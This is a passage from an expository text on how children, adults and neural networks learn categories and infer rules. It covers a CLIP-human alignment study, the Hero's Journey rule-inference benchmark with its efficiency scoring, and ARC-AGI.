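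But the conditions differed slightly for the children and the network. For a pair without labels, the experimenter told children only to look, while the network learned whether the two objects belonged to the same category. The children's score was the number of true members they picked, out of six, with no penalty for also picking objects from outside the category. The network's score counted both missed members and wrongly included objects. These differences make the overall averages hard to compare, but they can't easily explain why the order of size and shape reversed.

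Prior experience probably explains more of the difference. By the age of five, children have learned hundreds of names for things that share a shape, whereas the network had no earlier categories to learn from. Feinman and Lake showed that even a small network can acquire a shape bias from a few suitable categories, so a network that had first learned names for cups and spoons might have generalised much more like the children.

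When networks do have rich experience, they can share people's mistakes as well as their successes. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, asked 91 people to deliver gifts to two cartoon dinosaurs with opposite tastes. Each of the 120 gifts was a photograph the person had not seen before. For some people, the right dinosaur depended on how metallic the object was, and for others on how closely it was related to food or animals. Most people quickly learned this from the feedback without being told.

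Demircan and colleagues showed 86 trained networks the same photographs and recorded each network's internal representations. A simple classifier used those representations to learn what each dinosaur wanted, one photograph at a time, as people had. The researchers then tested how well the classifier's estimates predicted each person's next choice. The seven best networks were all CLIP models, which learn by matching pictures to their captions. Sixteen of the 86 networks predicted people's choices better than the features that actually defined the categories, so people's errors could not have been purely random.

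Captions brought networks closer to people's choices even when Demircan and colleagues compared networks of the same size that had learned from the same pictures. The amount of data CLIP networks learn from, at least 400 million pictures, is therefore probably not the only reason they resemble people. Captions record what people find worth mentioning, so a network that learns from them may take on some human priorities even though nobody trained it to copy people's choices in an experiment. The researchers adjusted the strength of each classifier's estimates to fit the human data, so the comparison shows that CLIP and people find similar pictures confusing, but not that CLIP would be equally confident or learn equally fast.

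### Finding a rule and using it

The number game reveals a learner's bias because several rules always remain possible. A different kind of test gives enough examples to determine the rule and checks whether the learner can find it. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built one as a text adventure called Hero's Journey. The player has to defeat a guardian, and the right weapon depends on the guardian's class and role. Nobody explains how, but the player can work it out from records of earlier adventures. For example, if rangers always require a colossal weapon and berserkers a grey one, a guardian who is both requires a colossal grey weapon, even if no earlier adventurer met that combination.

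The other rules are harder. In some, one attribute determines what the other means, or a certain role overrides everything else. In half of the tasks, the hidden rule determines which extra steps to take and in what order, rather than which weapon to buy.

A player could also win by trying every weapon, so the main score rewards efficiency. If trying everything would take *n* attempts and the player succeeds on attempt *t*, the efficiency is

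(n ÷ t − 1) ÷ (n − 1)

With nine possible weapons, success on the first attempt scores 1, on the third 0.25 and on the ninth 0. Zheng and colleagues multiplied the average efficiency by the share of games won. Separately, they asked players to state the rule.

People beat the best of six models by 13% on efficient success and by 30% on stating the rule. The size of this lead is uncertain because only seven people took part, two of them linguists, and they played one version of each task while the models played 20. The lead also may not hold against the strongest systems, because the models tested included GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, which are smaller and cheaper than the leading models of 2026.

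People who could state the rule generally won efficiently, while those who couldn't did poorly, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two scores. For the models the correlation was 0.54, and some won fairly often without being able to state anything close to the rule. Zheng and colleagues found one reason when they varied how many records two of the models could read. On most tasks, success rose until there were enough records to work out the rule, as it should for a learner looking for one. On one task, success peaked earlier and then fell, closely following the chance that a weapon simply copied from the records would be right, which was highest when there were few records.

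A model can also know more than a low score suggests. GPT-5.4-mini did considerably better when it only had to name the right steps than when it had to carry them out in the game. The game scores alone would underestimate how well it had generalised, much as a test that requires young children to speak can underestimate what they understand.

ARC-AGI, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, is the best-known set of puzzles about learning a rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out what turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then do the same to a new grid. Only one answer counts as correct, although other rules may fit the examples. To score well, a machine therefore has to favour the rules that the puzzle-writer found natural, and in that respect a high score is evidence of a human-like bias. But a person and a machine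 with equal scores may fail on different puzzles, or fail on the same ones in different ways. Comparing their wrong answers would show more about how each generalises, because a wrong grid often reveals which rule the solver applied.
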